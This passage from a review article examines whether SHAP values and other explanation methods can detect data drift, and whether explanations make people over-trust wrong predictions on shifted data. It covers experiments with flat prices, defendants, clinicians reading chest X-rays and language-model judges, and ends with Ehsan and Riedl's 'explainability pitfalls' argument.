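They altered the test data in two ways. They either added Gaussian noise, which is random error that averages zero, or multiplied each value by a random factor between 1.5 and 3.5 and then raised or lowered it, choosing the change so that performance would drop substantially. For a natural shift, they trained on the spending survey from 2017 to 2019 and tested on 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

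To judge stability, they ranked the features by average absolute SHAP value and compared the top features before and after the change. One measure is Jaccard similarity, the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. If two top-five lists share four features, they contain six distinct features in total, so the similarity is 4/6, or 67%. The other measure, rank agreement, is the share of positions at which both lists have the same feature. The table gives some of their results for the top five features, with AUROC in percent.

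| Data and change | Model | AUROC before | AUROC after | Jaccard similarity | Rank agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, 2020 | Random forest | 85.9 | 84.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Spending, 2020 | Boosted trees | 85.6 | 82.9 | 67% | 40% |
| Spending, rescaled | Boosted trees | 85.4 | 79.5 | 100% | 100% |
| Synthetic, Gaussian noise | Random forest | 94.7 | 84.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Crime, rescaled | Boosted trees | 89.4 | 81.4 | 67% | 20% |
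| Credit, Gaussian noise | Random forest | 75.7 | 75.7 | 100% | 100% |

The synthetic data give the clearest support for the paper's warning, because the AUROC fell by ten points while the top five features stayed in the same order. But across the paper's 22 comparisons, the top five changed in nine of the 11 where the AUROC fell by more than two points, and in only four of the 11 where it fell little or not at all. So a change in the ranking tended to go with worse performance, although it was not a reliable sign. Stable SHAP values are hardly a failure where the AUROC also stayed the same, as with the credit data.

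Zafar and colleagues also tested whether drift could harm one group more than another. They disturbed only age and race in the COMPAS data and measured the false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders who the random forest predicted would reoffend.

| Group | False positives before | After mild drift | After strong drift | Accuracy before | Accuracy after strong drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
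| Protected | 37.8% | 44.5% | 70.4% | 63.9% | 59.8% |
| Privileged | 10.2% | 13.2% | 36.2% | 68.0% | 63.6% |

Age was not among the top five features by SHAP value before or after the drift. An auditor who looked only at that list would have had no reason to suspect that the model now wrongly flagged most people in the protected group who did not reoffend.

### How far the disagreement comes from the measure

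A ranking leaves out most of what SHAP values contain. If every contribution doubled, the model's predictions would be twice as far from the average, but the top features and their order would stay the same. The ranking also misses the shift in the example where two features swap ranges, because each feature's average absolute SHAP value rises from 0.25 to 1, so the two are tied before and after. Mougan Navarro also found that the importance ranking was among his weakest monitors and often levelled off while the shift was still growing.

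Using the full SHAP values doesn't guarantee that a detector will find a shift. If the contributions are spread evenly around zero, doubling them leaves their averages at zero, and a logistic regression could not separate the old values from the new ones. A detector made of decision trees could, because it can learn that values far from zero in either direction are new.

In the COMPAS test, the full SHAP values must have changed. False positives in the protected group rose by 33 points while accuracy fell by only 4, which is possible only if the model also correctly flagged many more people who did reoffend. The model was therefore predicting reoffending far more often, which requires the SHAP values to change. Counting positive predictions would also have revealed the change, but not that it had hurt one group more.

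What SHAP values can reveal depends on the kind of drift as well as the measure. Zafar and colleagues describe their noise as covariate drift, but they changed the recorded inputs without changing the outcomes. A person's recorded age then predicts the outcome less well than before, which is a change in P(Y|X). Part of the lost performance therefore came from concept drift, and no summary of SHAP values could have measured that part.

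Zafar and colleagues propose combining SHAP with three other signals: a detector of changes in the inputs, an estimate of performance from the model's own confidence, and a small decision tree fitted to imitate the model. Their system raises an alert if any of these signals changes enough. It raised one in all 22 comparisons, including those in which performance did not fall. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge the risk of false alarms, but the study had no comparison without drift, so the false alarm rate is unknown. The decision tree is a particular concern because they refitted it on the changed data, and small trees can pick different features just because the sample is different.

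### Explaining a change in the average prediction

Once a team knows that predictions have changed, it can ask which groups of people caused the change. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to divide the change among subgroups, instead of dividing one prediction among features.

Suppose a model gives employed applicants an 80% chance of a loan and others 30%. If the share of employed applicants rises from 60% to 70%, the average prediction rises from 60% to 65%, and the whole increase comes from the change in employment. With more subgroups, the method switches their proportions from old to new one at a time and averages each switch's effect over every possible order, as SHAP does with features.

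In a real example, a random forest predicted whether breast tumours were malignant. The average prediction was 25 percentage points lower for cases reported after January 1989 than for cases from that month. Nearly all of the difference came from a larger share of samples with low scores for normal nucleoli, a feature of the cell nucleus. Bewley and colleagues based this explanation on the tree in the forest that left the least of the change unexplained, 0.4%. Other trees left up to 31% unexplained and might have suggested a different explanation. The method doesn't use outcomes, so it can't show whether the lower predictions were correct.

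### Does the alarm come before the failure?

A monitor is most useful if it gives warning before the model starts to fail. In *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) tested whether changes in explanations give such a warning for a model that classifies whole graphs (networks of nodes joined by links). A separate explainer scored how much each link mattered. They used conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels meant to include the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%, and counted the model as failing when the sets included the true label less often than that.

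They expected an early warning only if the model has what they call a plan B. Suppose the model can recognise a positive graph by either of two patterns, A and B, and A gradually disappears. The predictions stay correct because B is still there, but the attributions move from A to B. If B later disappears too, the predictions fail, but the shift in attributions can set off the alarm before that happens.

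They fixed their predictions in advance and ran each kind of change 30 times. Their main alarm responds when links that used to matter lose importance. They later added an alarm that responds when importance moves between kinds of link. The table shows how many steps before the failure the alarm came. Negative numbers mean it came after the failure.

| Change | Median lead, main alarm | Median lead, either alarm |
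|---|---|---|
| Links in A thin out | +9 | +14.5 |
| Nodes in A disappear | +13 | +13 |
| Nodes in A disappear and irrelevant links appear | +8 | +8 |
| Links in A reroute through new nodes | −14 | +8.5 |
| A and B collapse together | −1 | 0 |
| Links elsewhere become denser | No alarm in 30 runs | Alarm in 29 of 30 runs |
| Harmless change | No alarm in 30 runs | Alarm in 1 of 10 new runs |

Denser links are the worrying case because the model failed in all 30 runs with them and the main alarm never went off. The added alarm detected nearly all of these failures.

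The results fit the plan B explanation well. Of 30 models that differed only in the randomness of their training, 18 kept an accuracy of at least 96% when the researchers deleted A. When nodes in A disappeared, the alarm came a median of 29 steps before the failure in these 18 models, but typically after it in the other 12.

Szandala and Raczkowski then added artificial drift to real networks of Bitcoin transactions in two stages, first removing well-connected nodes and later making illicit transactions resemble legal ones. The main alarm sounded in all 15 runs with drift, a median of 27 steps before the failure, and in none of the 15 runs without it. This is an impressive record, but the researchers had put the harmless stage first. Monitors that looked only at the structure of the graphs or at the network's internal representation warned slightly earlier but raised two or three false alarms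 in 15 runs.

The only natural failure in the Bitcoin data followed the sudden closure of an online black market, and none of the label-free alarms gave any warning in 15 runs. No one has yet tested whether attributions can warn of a real, gradual decline on graphs. The pandemic reached Michigan's hospital within weeks, so it may have been more like the black-market closure than a slow decline.

### Explaining the errors instead of the predictions

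A team that does receive true outcomes can use the setting that applies SHAP to the model's loss instead of its prediction. Writing y for the true outcome, the SHAP values then divide up the error:

Σ φᵢ = loss(x, y) − average loss

A negative value means the feature reduced the prediction's error, and a positive value means it increased the error. Plotting these values over time can reveal concept drift because they depend on y.

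Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, tried this with a model that predicts how long hospital procedures will take. They had 147,000 procedures and 2,185 features, trained the model on the first year and treated the next three as deployment. They found three problems:

- They deliberately swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13 partway through. The overall error showed nothing unusual, while the plot for room 6 changed abruptly at the right moment.
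- The plot for general anaesthesia had a spike soon after deployment began. It came from a temporary fault in the hospital's record system that nobody had noticed.
- A record of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, at first made predictions more accurate and gradually came to make them worse. New technology and staffing had changed how long the procedure to treat it took.

The third case is concept drift in a real hospital, and the plot also showed which feature to look at. Loss plots are therefore more informative about failures than any of the methods that use only inputs. However, they require the true outcomes. The hospital learns a procedure's duration the same day, but a model that predicts death within five years would require a five-year wait.

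A team would also have to watch 2,185 plots. If each had a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, about 109 would raise one at each check. It may be more practical to wait for a general alarm and then use SHAP to look for the cause. *DriftGuard* (Alam, Rahman and Sadeqa, 2026) does this for retail forecasts. It raises an alarm when at least three of four other detectors agree, and only then computes SHAP values to find which features are responsible.

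### Gradient-based detectors for a single input

All these methods need a batch of inputs, but some detectors use gradients to score one input at a time. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, introduced GradNorm, which scores an image by the size of the gradient on the network's weights when the target is equal probability for every class. They expected larger gradients for images similar to the training data.

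For the last layer of the network, the score reduces to a simple product. Let h be the list of numbers that the last layer receives, p the predicted probabilities and C the number of classes. Then

GradNorm = Σ |hⱼ| × Σ |p_c − 1/C|

The GradNorm score is high when the last layer receives strong signals and the prediction clearly favours some class. GradNorm is a detector rather than a feature attribution because it uses gradients for the network's weights, not for the pixels, so it doesn't show which part of the image is unusual.

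Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on a network trained on ImageNet, using four collections of images from categories the network had never learned. They set each detector to accept 95% of familiar images and counted how many unfamiliar ones it wrongly accepted. GradNorm still accepted 54.7% of the unfamiliar images on average, but this was a clear improvement on 71.0% for the best earlier method they tested and 77.0% for the model's plain confidence.

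*GAIA*, the detector that counts zero gradients in the inner layers, also scores one image at a time. It calculates gradients for each class and combines them into a single number. The zero-counting version wrongly accepted an average of 3% of unfamiliar images in one test setting and 39% in another.

Both detectors still depend on many other inputs. A GradNorm score of 40 can't be interpreted until someone has scored many familiar images and found the threshold that accepts 95% of them.

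### What a monitoring team can learn

In the sepsis model with two features, age and lactate, each year of age adds 0.4 points of risk, and the training patients' bars for age range from −8 to +8. If the hospital's patients become five years older on average, the average bar for age rises from 0 to +2. Nobody could notice this on one patient's chart, because a bar of +2 is ordinary. But the average over 100 patients normally varies by only about 0.5 points, so a rise of 2 points would stand out.

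The team could have found the change just as easily from the patients' ages. The SHAP values also show that the change has raised the average predicted risk by 2 points, which helps the team decide whether it matters. With 20 laboratory values, several of which may be drifting at once, knowing how much each one affects the predictions would save a lot of work. The team can also compare the date the change began with that of a software update or the opening of a new clinic, which a nurse with one chart cannot do.

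Even with 100,000 charts, the team needs outcomes to find out whether the predictions for the older patients are wrong, but it knows which patients to check first.

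## Do explanations raise trust in wrong predictions on shifted data?

Nurses and doctors usually see one explanation chart at a time and have no monitoring team to consult. The chart may influence them even if it doesn't show that their patients differ from the training data. If a list of sensible medical reasons makes a wrong prediction more convincing, the explanation causes overreliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. Overreliance would do the most damage in a hospital where the model has already begun to make more mistakes.

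### The experiment that would answer the question

To answer this question, researchers would need to show one group of participants a model's predictions with explanations and another group the same predictions without them. Both groups would judge some cases that resemble the training data and some that don't. The researchers would then count how often each group accepted wrong predictions on each kind of case.

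Let a be the share of wrong predictions that people accept. The effect of the explanation on shifted data is

a(explanation, shifted) − a(no explanation, shifted)

To find out whether the shift makes the effect worse, the researchers would subtract the same difference for familiar data:

[a(explanation, shifted) − a(no explanation, shifted)] − [a(explanation, familiar) − a(no explanation, familiar)]

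An explanation can do more damage after a shift even if this last number is zero. Suppose that people accept 70% of predictions without a chart and 80% with one, whether the predictions are right or wrong. The model is wrong in 10 of 100 familiar cases and in 40 of 100 shifted cases. In a yes-or-no task, where rejecting a wrong prediction gives the right answer, the results per 100 cases are:

| | Familiar, no chart | Familiar, chart | Shifted, no chart | Shifted, chart |
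|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 63 | 72 | 42 | 48 |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 3 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| Correct decisions | 66 | 74 | 54 | 56 |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 7 | 8 | 28 | 32 |

With the chart, people accept one more wrong prediction on familiar data and four more on shifted data. They also accept more correct predictions, so their accuracy rises on both. A study that measured only accuracy would therefore miss the overreliance. Accuracy would fall only if the model were wrong more than half the time.

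Few experiments come close to this design. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, point out that researchers typically split one data set at random, so the cases people judge follow the same distribution as the training data. But Chiang and Yin (2021), in *You'd Better Stop!*, studied people's reliance on models under covariate shift, and the 54-person study of dog classifiers included breeds that the model had never learned, although every participant saw an attribution map.

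### Flats with more bathrooms than bedrooms

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, came closest to the full design with human participants. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York flats with the help of a linear model. The simpler of its two versions was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

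About half of the people who had a model saw its weights, which in a linear model give nearly the same information as SHAP values. The others saw only the predicted price. Another version of the model used eight features, including the number of bedrooms, and the two versions gave the same rounded prediction for almost every flat. All participants saw the same eight facts about each flat.

Most of the flats were ordinary. The last two were not. One was a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, for which the simpler model predicted $1.19 million although it had sold for about $649,000. The other was an invented flat with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, and the simpler model's prediction for it was

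3 × $350,000 + 726 × $1,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000

Neither version of the model uses the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so both add the full $350,000 for a third bathroom in a one-bedroom flat.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the model's weights stayed closer to its inflated price for the three-bathroom flat (p = 0.003). The paper's test statistics imply an average difference of about $37,000, or a fifth of the standard deviation among participants. The second experiment repeated the test with 750 new people and divided all prices by ten, in case New York's prices had confused the first group. Seeing the weights again did modest harm, with a difference of about $6,700 on a prediction of roughly $150,000, or a third of a standard deviation.

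The results for the real two-bathroom flat are less clear. In both experiments, seeing the weights made no significant difference to how far people moved from the model's prediction. But in analyses the researchers had not planned, people who saw the weights estimated the flat's price less accurately.

For ordinary flats, the pattern was the opposite. In the first experiment, people who saw the weights strayed slightly further from the model's predictions, although they would have done better to copy them. The weights therefore didn't make people more trusting in general, since people followed the model a little less where it worked well and a little more where it failed badly. In the second experiment, the difference for ordinary flats was no longer significant.

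Most of the extra error came from the prediction itself. In the first two experiments, a group without a model did worse on ordinary flats than people with one, but better on the real two-bathroom flat. In the second experiment, having a model increased the average error on that flat by about 0.6 standard deviations, while seeing the weights as well as the prediction added about 0.2.

People's reported trust was a poor guide to their behavior. In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were more confident in its predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, than people who had the eight-feature model with hidden weights. But they followed the model no more closely on ordinary flats. In the second experiment, the difference in confidence was not significant.

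### When people noticed the unusual flat

The harm did not appear in the third experiment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked 1,000 new people to price all 12 flats on their own before they learned that there was a model. They then saw the model's predictions and could revise their estimates. People who saw the weights were about as good as everyone else at correcting the predictions for the unusual flats. The researchers suggest that making an estimate first led people to look at each flat properly.

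The fourth experiment tested this idea on 800 people, using only the two-feature model. For each unusual flat, half of them saw a message in red that its combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and that they should take this into account. One such flat was the three-bathroom flat from before. Another had three bathrooms in only 350 square feet and a predicted price of $1.14 million.

Without the message, people who saw the weights were again closer to the inflated predictions, by about a third of a standard deviation for each flat. With the message, people on average moved further from the predictions, and the difference between visible and hidden weights was no longer significant. The difference was practically zero for the three-bathroom flat, but the result was less certain for the tiny flat (p = 0.10).

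Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights overloaded people with information. This is plausible for the model with eight features, but the version in the fourth experiment displayed only two weights and a constant. The display may instead have drawn attention to bathrooms and floor area, which the model used, and away from bedrooms, which it didn't. A SHAP chart that listed only the most influential features could have the same effect. The experiments can't separate the two explanations, but the red message would help in either case.

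Seeing the weights helped the researchers themselves. They chose the unusual flats because they could see that the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, and they say such cases would have been harder to find with a black box. As with the shortcuts in X-rays, knowing how the model worked was more useful to people looking for its faults than to people trying to make a decision with it.

These four experiments vary both the explanation and the type of input, and they measure behaviour. Their main weakness is that they used only three unfamiliar inputs. All three were flats that the researchers chose because the model would overprice them, and two were invented. A real shift includes many cases where the model still happens to be right, and an unfamiliar patient is usually harder to recognise as unfamiliar than a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

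### Young defendants and short biographies

Liu and colleagues used far more unfamiliar cases. They set three tasks, each with 1,296 participants:

- predicting whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial
- predicting whether a defendant would reoffend within two years
- working out which of five professions a person had from a short online biography

They created the shift by leaving some cases out of the training data. The first task's model was trained only on defendants aged 25 or over, the second's only on defendants aged 26 or over, and the third's only on biographies of at least 281 characters. Each participant judged ten cases like the training data and ten with younger defendants or shorter biographies. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the models and of people judging without their help.

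| Task | Familiar: model | Familiar: people alone | Unfamiliar: model | Unfamiliar: people alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release before trial | 68.4 | 60.9 | 55.0 | 55.9 |
| Reoffending | 65.5 | 60.0 | 56.1 | 54.5 |
| Profession | 84.1 | 63.5 | 76.6 | 68.4 |

The explanations coloured each feature of a defendant by whether it counted for or against the prediction, or highlighted the ten most important words in a biography. Some participants had an interactive version that let them change a defendant's age with a slider, or delete a word from the biography, and see whether the prediction changed.

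In both tasks about defendants, people agreed with wrong predictions less often on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones, which seems to contradict the worry about overreliance. This pattern did not hold in the profession task, where people agreed with the model more often on the short biographies overall.

Neither result isolates the effect of the explanations. The study's six groups differed in the help they received during a short training phase and during the judgments themselves. While judging, three groups saw the model's predictions together with highlights, and the other three saw neither. Because no group saw the predictions alone, the study does not show whether people would have accepted more or fewer wrong predictions without the highlights.

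The lower agreement on unfamiliar cases may also have little to do with trust. In a yes-or-no task, a person who disagrees with a wrong prediction has got that case right. The model's mistakes about 20-year-olds may have been easier for people to avoid making themselves than its mistakes about 40-year-olds, even if they never thought about the training data. The full design addresses this by comparing people who judge the same cases with and without an explanation.

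### Checking an explanation against common sense

Before the main experiments, Liu and colleagues watched 15 people work through the tasks while thinking aloud. They tended to reject a prediction when its explanation clashed with their intuitions. One participant objected that the model treated a violent offence as a sign that the defendant would comply with the terms of release, when it should have been a sign of the opposite. The researchers suggest that the pattern could be real, because defendants who face serious consequences may be more careful.

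Ribeiro and colleagues recommended this kind of check. It can expose absurd reasons, but it also leads people to reject sound reasons that surprise them. When the data shift, it may also lead people to accept a reason that is no longer valid because it still sounds obvious, as fever did at Michigan.

Interactive explanations did not improve people's decisions. Participants in the tasks about defendants found them more useful than the plain highlights, but were also more likely to name age and race as important features and made more mistakes when they disagreed with the model. Age was the feature that set these cases apart from the training data. The slider showed how the prediction changed with a defendant's age, but not that the training data began at age 25 or 26.

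### Clinicians with a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested heat maps on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. Their accuracy without a model was 73.0%.

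Each clinician then saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half the clinicians also saw heat maps. The table shows how many percentage points the clinicians' accuracy changed from the 73.0% baseline.

| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

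*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (University of Michigan, 2023) describes a study in which researchers trained one biased model to predict age, then presented its output as the likelihood of pneumonia. Its heat maps highlighted signs of old age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it, even though the heat map showed the model's fault.

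The heat maps gave clinicians little protection from the biased model's errors, but they didn't lower accuracy. Clinicians who saw the maps were 2.3 points more accurate than those who saw only the model's predictions (95% confidence interval from 2.7 points less accurate to 7.2 points more accurate). The experiment is therefore good evidence that heat maps don't greatly reduce accuracy in this situation.

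Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians a biased model, whereas a clinician at a new hospital may be using a sound model on patients unlike those in its training data. The maps in that study pointed to the wrong part of the body, so an attentive clinician had a reason to object. At a new hospital, the map for a false alarm can look sensible, as in the test by Chapagai and colleagues. Such a map would give the clinician less reason to object and might reassure her more. The harm could therefore be larger under a shift than in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, but that is a guess until someone tests it.

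In a smaller experiment with brain scans, a model's predictions also helped readers far more than saliency maps did. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, reports that 35 neurosurgeons read 25 scans, first without help, then with the model's predictions, and finally with saliency maps as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions and to 88.5% with the maps added, but the second gain was not significant. It might also have come from practice, since the neurosurgeons saw the maps last.

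### Corrupted data and written explanations

In an experiment published in May 2026, Lukassen and colleagues varied both the explanations and whether the data was shifted, but their judges were language models. The judges had to decide whether a forecast of a household's weekly electricity use was reliable. The forecasting model used the household's consumption in the previous seven weeks, the time of year and the number of public holidays.

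To create shifted data, the researchers changed the consumption recorded for previous weeks, lowering it in the cold season and raising it in the warm season. They then ran the forecasting model and SHAP again. The SHAP values correctly described how the model had reached its new forecasts, although those forecasts were now based on false figures. A language model turned these values into a written explanation of at most six points. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, then judged each forecast with or without the explanation.

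| Data | Written explanation | Judged reliable | Judged unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | No | 95.0% | 5.0% |
| Genuine | Yes | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| Corrupted | No | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| Corrupted | Yes | 85.0% | 15.0% |

The judges missed most of the corrupted cases even without the text, and adding it halved the number they caught. Lukassen and colleagues call this false reassurance. The model that wrote the text could have pointed out that a household had apparently used very little electricity in January, but it generally presented the misleading SHAP values as though they made sense.

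The text made the judges call everything reliable more often, but did not specifically weaken their ability to tell genuine data from corrupted data. In the paper's statistical model, the text divided the odds of an "unreliable" verdict by about 3.2 for genuine data and about 3.1 for corrupted data. The paper reports a significant interaction between corruption and text, but its analysis counts correct verdicts. Calling a forecast reliable is correct for genuine data and wrong for corrupted data, so a general reluctance to call forecasts unreliable would produce this interaction by itself. Similarly, people in the invented example accepted more of everything, which did harm mainly after the shift.

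The experiment doesn't show what effect SHAP values have, because the judges saw them in every condition. Another experiment in the paper compared judgments with and without SHAP values, but only on genuine data. The judges correctly estimated the size of the forecast's error in 35.8% of cases without SHAP values and 38.3% with them, which is not a significant difference. Their confidence rose only from 3.33 to 3.41 on a five-point scale.

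A further experiment tested whether the content of the explanation mattered. Some judges read the explanation for the forecast they were judging, while others read one from a different week. Average confidence was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. The increase for the wrong explanation narrowly missed statistical significance, and neither explanation significantly improved accuracy. Having any explanation at all may therefore have raised confidence. Psychologists have described mental shortcuts that could have a similar effect on people, but the judges here were two language models, so the result may not apply to people. Newer models might also read the data more critically.

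### Explanations when the data have not shifted

Human studies on familiar data can at least show whether explanations make people more selective about the advice they accept or just more willing to agree. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable. The participants had advice from a language model that was right for 75% of the listings, and half also read its written explanations.

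The researchers also varied how detailed the advice was. Half of the participants saw only an overall verdict, while the others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications. The table shows how each addition changed people's behaviour.

| Addition | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Written explanations | 69.9% → 74.6% | 40.0% → 37.7% |
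| Separate verdicts | 69.8% → 74.7% | 41.9% → 35.8% |

Separate verdicts and written explanations both led people to accept right advice more often. Separate verdicts also led them to accept wrong advice more often. Written explanations changed how often people rejected wrong advice by too little to distinguish from chance, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about eight percentage points to a rise of about four. Mishra and colleagues found no sign that either addition helped people tell right advice from wrong.

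Written explanations improved people's decisions by about three points, mainly because most of the advice was right. If p is the share of right advice, the change in accuracy is

p × (rise in right advice accepted) − (1 − p) × (fall in wrong advice rejected)

For separate verdicts, this comes to 0.75 × 4.9 − 0.25 × 6.1, a gain of about 2 points. If people kept behaving the same way as the advice got worse, the gain would reach zero when 55% of the advice was right, which is about how accurate Liu and colleagues' model was on young defendants awaiting trial. For written explanations, the gain would reach zero when a third of the advice was right, though this figure is very uncertain. People might notice that the advice had got worse and change their behaviour, which would need to be tested in an experiment with shifted data.

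Other research on familiar data has mixed results. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations led people to accept more incorrect recommendations without improving overall results. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which feature-importance explanations, the kind closest to SHAP and LIME, led people to accept more correct advice without accepting more incorrect advice. They also cite a meta-analysis in which AI advice improved people's performance, but adding explanations didn't improve it further. An average effect of zero could combine benefit in some settings with harm in others, so it doesn't show how explanations affect people's decisions after a shift.

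### What is shown, suggested and untested

The table compares the main experiments with the design that would answer the question.

| Study | Predictions with and without the explanation? | Familiar and unfamiliar inputs? | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Yes, visible weights | Yes, but only three unusual flats | Laypeople |
| Liu and colleagues | No | Yes | Laypeople |
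| Jabbour and colleagues | Yes, heat maps | No, a biased model instead | Clinicians |
| Lukassen and colleagues | Yes, written text, with SHAP values throughout | Yes | Language models |
| Mishra and colleagues | Yes, written text | No | Laypeople |

The flat-price experiments show that seeing how a model works can make laypeople slightly worse at correcting a large error on an odd input, and that this harm shrinks or disappears when something makes them notice the oddity. The experiments with used cars and electricity forecasts suggest, more broadly, that explanations make people more willing to accept any output, right or wrong. If so, an explanation could help at the hospital where the developers tested the model and do harm at another where the model is wrong more often, even if clinicians respond to it in the same way. The trial with clinicians is a reason to doubt this effect, because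 heat maps did not increase the harm done by a biased model.

None of these five studies compared people who saw only the predictions on shifted data with people who also saw SHAP charts, LIME explanations or heat maps. It is therefore still unknown whether such explanations would raise a doctor's trust in wrong predictions at a new hospital.

Such an experiment would have to be large. If people accept about half of all wrong predictions, detecting a 10-point difference between the explanation's effect on familiar data and its effect on shifted data would require about 780 judgments of wrong predictions in each of the four combinations, or about 3,100 in all. This assumes the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference and treats every judgment as independent. Mishra and colleagues collected 3,840 judgments, but only a quarter of them concerned wrong advice. If the model is wrong in 10%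 of familiar cases, each group would have to judge about 7,800 familiar cases to see 780 errors.

The researchers could save effort by choosing cases that the model gets wrong, but people trust a model less once they have seen it make a mistake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed participants the unusual flats last for this reason. A doctor at a new hospital may not find out for days that a prediction was wrong, so an experiment that let participants discover errors quickly would probably underestimate how long she would keep trusting the model.

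## What is the explainability pitfalls argument, and does it hold?

In some of the experiments with the apartment-price model, people who saw the model's weights corrected its worst errors slightly less. The weights were accurate, and the researchers didn't intend to mislead anyone. Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology call this kind of unintended harm an explainability pitfall. They introduced the term in *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) and expanded the argument in a 2024 version for the journal *Patterns*.

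### The argument

Ehsan and Riedl define explainability pitfalls as negative effects of adding an explanation to an AI system that nobody anticipated and that arise without any intention to manipulate users. Their examples include misplaced trust and an inflated idea of what the system can do. The argument has four steps:

1. Explanations can harm users even when the designers mean well.
2. These harms are not dark patterns, which are designs that someone creates to trick users.
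3. The harms often show only after people have used an explanation, when their behaviour turns out to differ from what the designers expected.
4. Designers therefore have to look for such harms, and good intentions don't excuse them from doing so.

The term "dark pattern" comes from interface design, where a typical example is a subscription that takes one click to start and a long phone call to cancel. Explanations can be dark patterns too. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) warns that companies could combine explanations with psychological data about their users to win trust that a system doesn't deserve. Ehsan and Riedl say that a pitfall becomes a dark pattern once someone exploits it on purpose. For example, if people trust a system more because it displays numbers, a dishonest company can display manipulated numbers to gain their trust.

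The right remedy depends on the designers' intent. A ban on deceptive design might stop the dishonest company, but it would do nothing about a hospital chart whose designers believed it would make doctors more careful.

### Three robots that took the same actions

Ehsan and Riedl support the argument with a case study from *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024). The participants were 96 students on a university AI course and 83 people recruited online who knew nothing about programming or AI. They imagined being stranded on another planet and watched videos of robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch them food.

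The three robots took identical actions and differed only in the text that appeared as they moved. One gave a reason for each action in plain English. Another merely announced the action, for example "I will move right". The third displayed a row of numbers. These were Q-values, the robot's estimates of how good each possible action a would be in its current situation s, and they determined what it did:

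chosen action = the a with the highest Q(s, a)

The numbers were accurate, but the researchers didn't tell participants what they were or which action each one belonged to. Even labelled Q-values show only that one action is better than another, not why.

Participants ranked the robots on five qualities and gave their reasons in writing. The table compares the robot that displayed numbers with the robot that announced its actions.

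| Quality | AI students ranked higher | People without an AI background ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | Announcing robot | Announcing robot |
| Friendliness | Announcing robot | Announcing robot |
| Confidence that it can do the task | Neither | Announcing robot |
| Willingness to give it a second chance | Neither | Announcing robot |
| Intelligence | Numbers robot | Neither |

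The students found the numbers robot harder to understand but still considered it more intelligent. In their written answers, they associated mathematics with logical thinking, and one wrote that it had "an aura of intelligence". Many also expected to be able to use the numbers later to diagnose the robot's behaviour, although Q-values can't reveal the cause of a failure. Participants without an AI background who credited the robot with intelligence instead took their inability to understand its numbers as a sign that it must be clever.

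Ehsan and Riedl conclude that both groups had unwarranted faith in numbers. The rankings support this only partly. Even on intelligence, the students ranked the robot that gave reasons above the one that displayed numbers. They were no more confident in the numbers robot's ability than in the announcing robot's, and people without an AI background were less confident in it. Participants couldn't rank robots as tied, but the intelligence rankings from people without an AI background showed no overall preference, as they should, since all three robots behaved the same way. The evidence that this group trusted numbers too much therefore comes from what some of its members wrote. The students' ranking is firmer evidence that an explanation can make a system look more intelligent without making it easier to understand.

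### The proposed remedies

Ehsan and Riedl recommend action at three levels. Researchers should study how different kinds of people interpret explanations, because the same misplaced trust can have different causes, as it did with the robots. Laboratory studies can also reveal a pitfall before it causes harm in real use.

Designers should encourage users to reflect on explanations, because people tend to accept them without much thought unless something requires effort from them. Designers could therefore ask users what would have happened if some input had been different, or use seamful design, which deliberately shows users some of a system's limits.

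Organisations should train designers and users to recognise pitfalls. In one exercise, managers imagine the worst possible headline about their product. The 2024 version adds that designers should be able to resist pressure to put a product's growth first.

The paper doesn't test any of these remedies, and it lists how to assess the training as an open question. The recommendation to study users follows most directly from the argument, because finding a harm that appears only in use requires watching people use the explanation.

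### How close the case study comes to a SHAP chart

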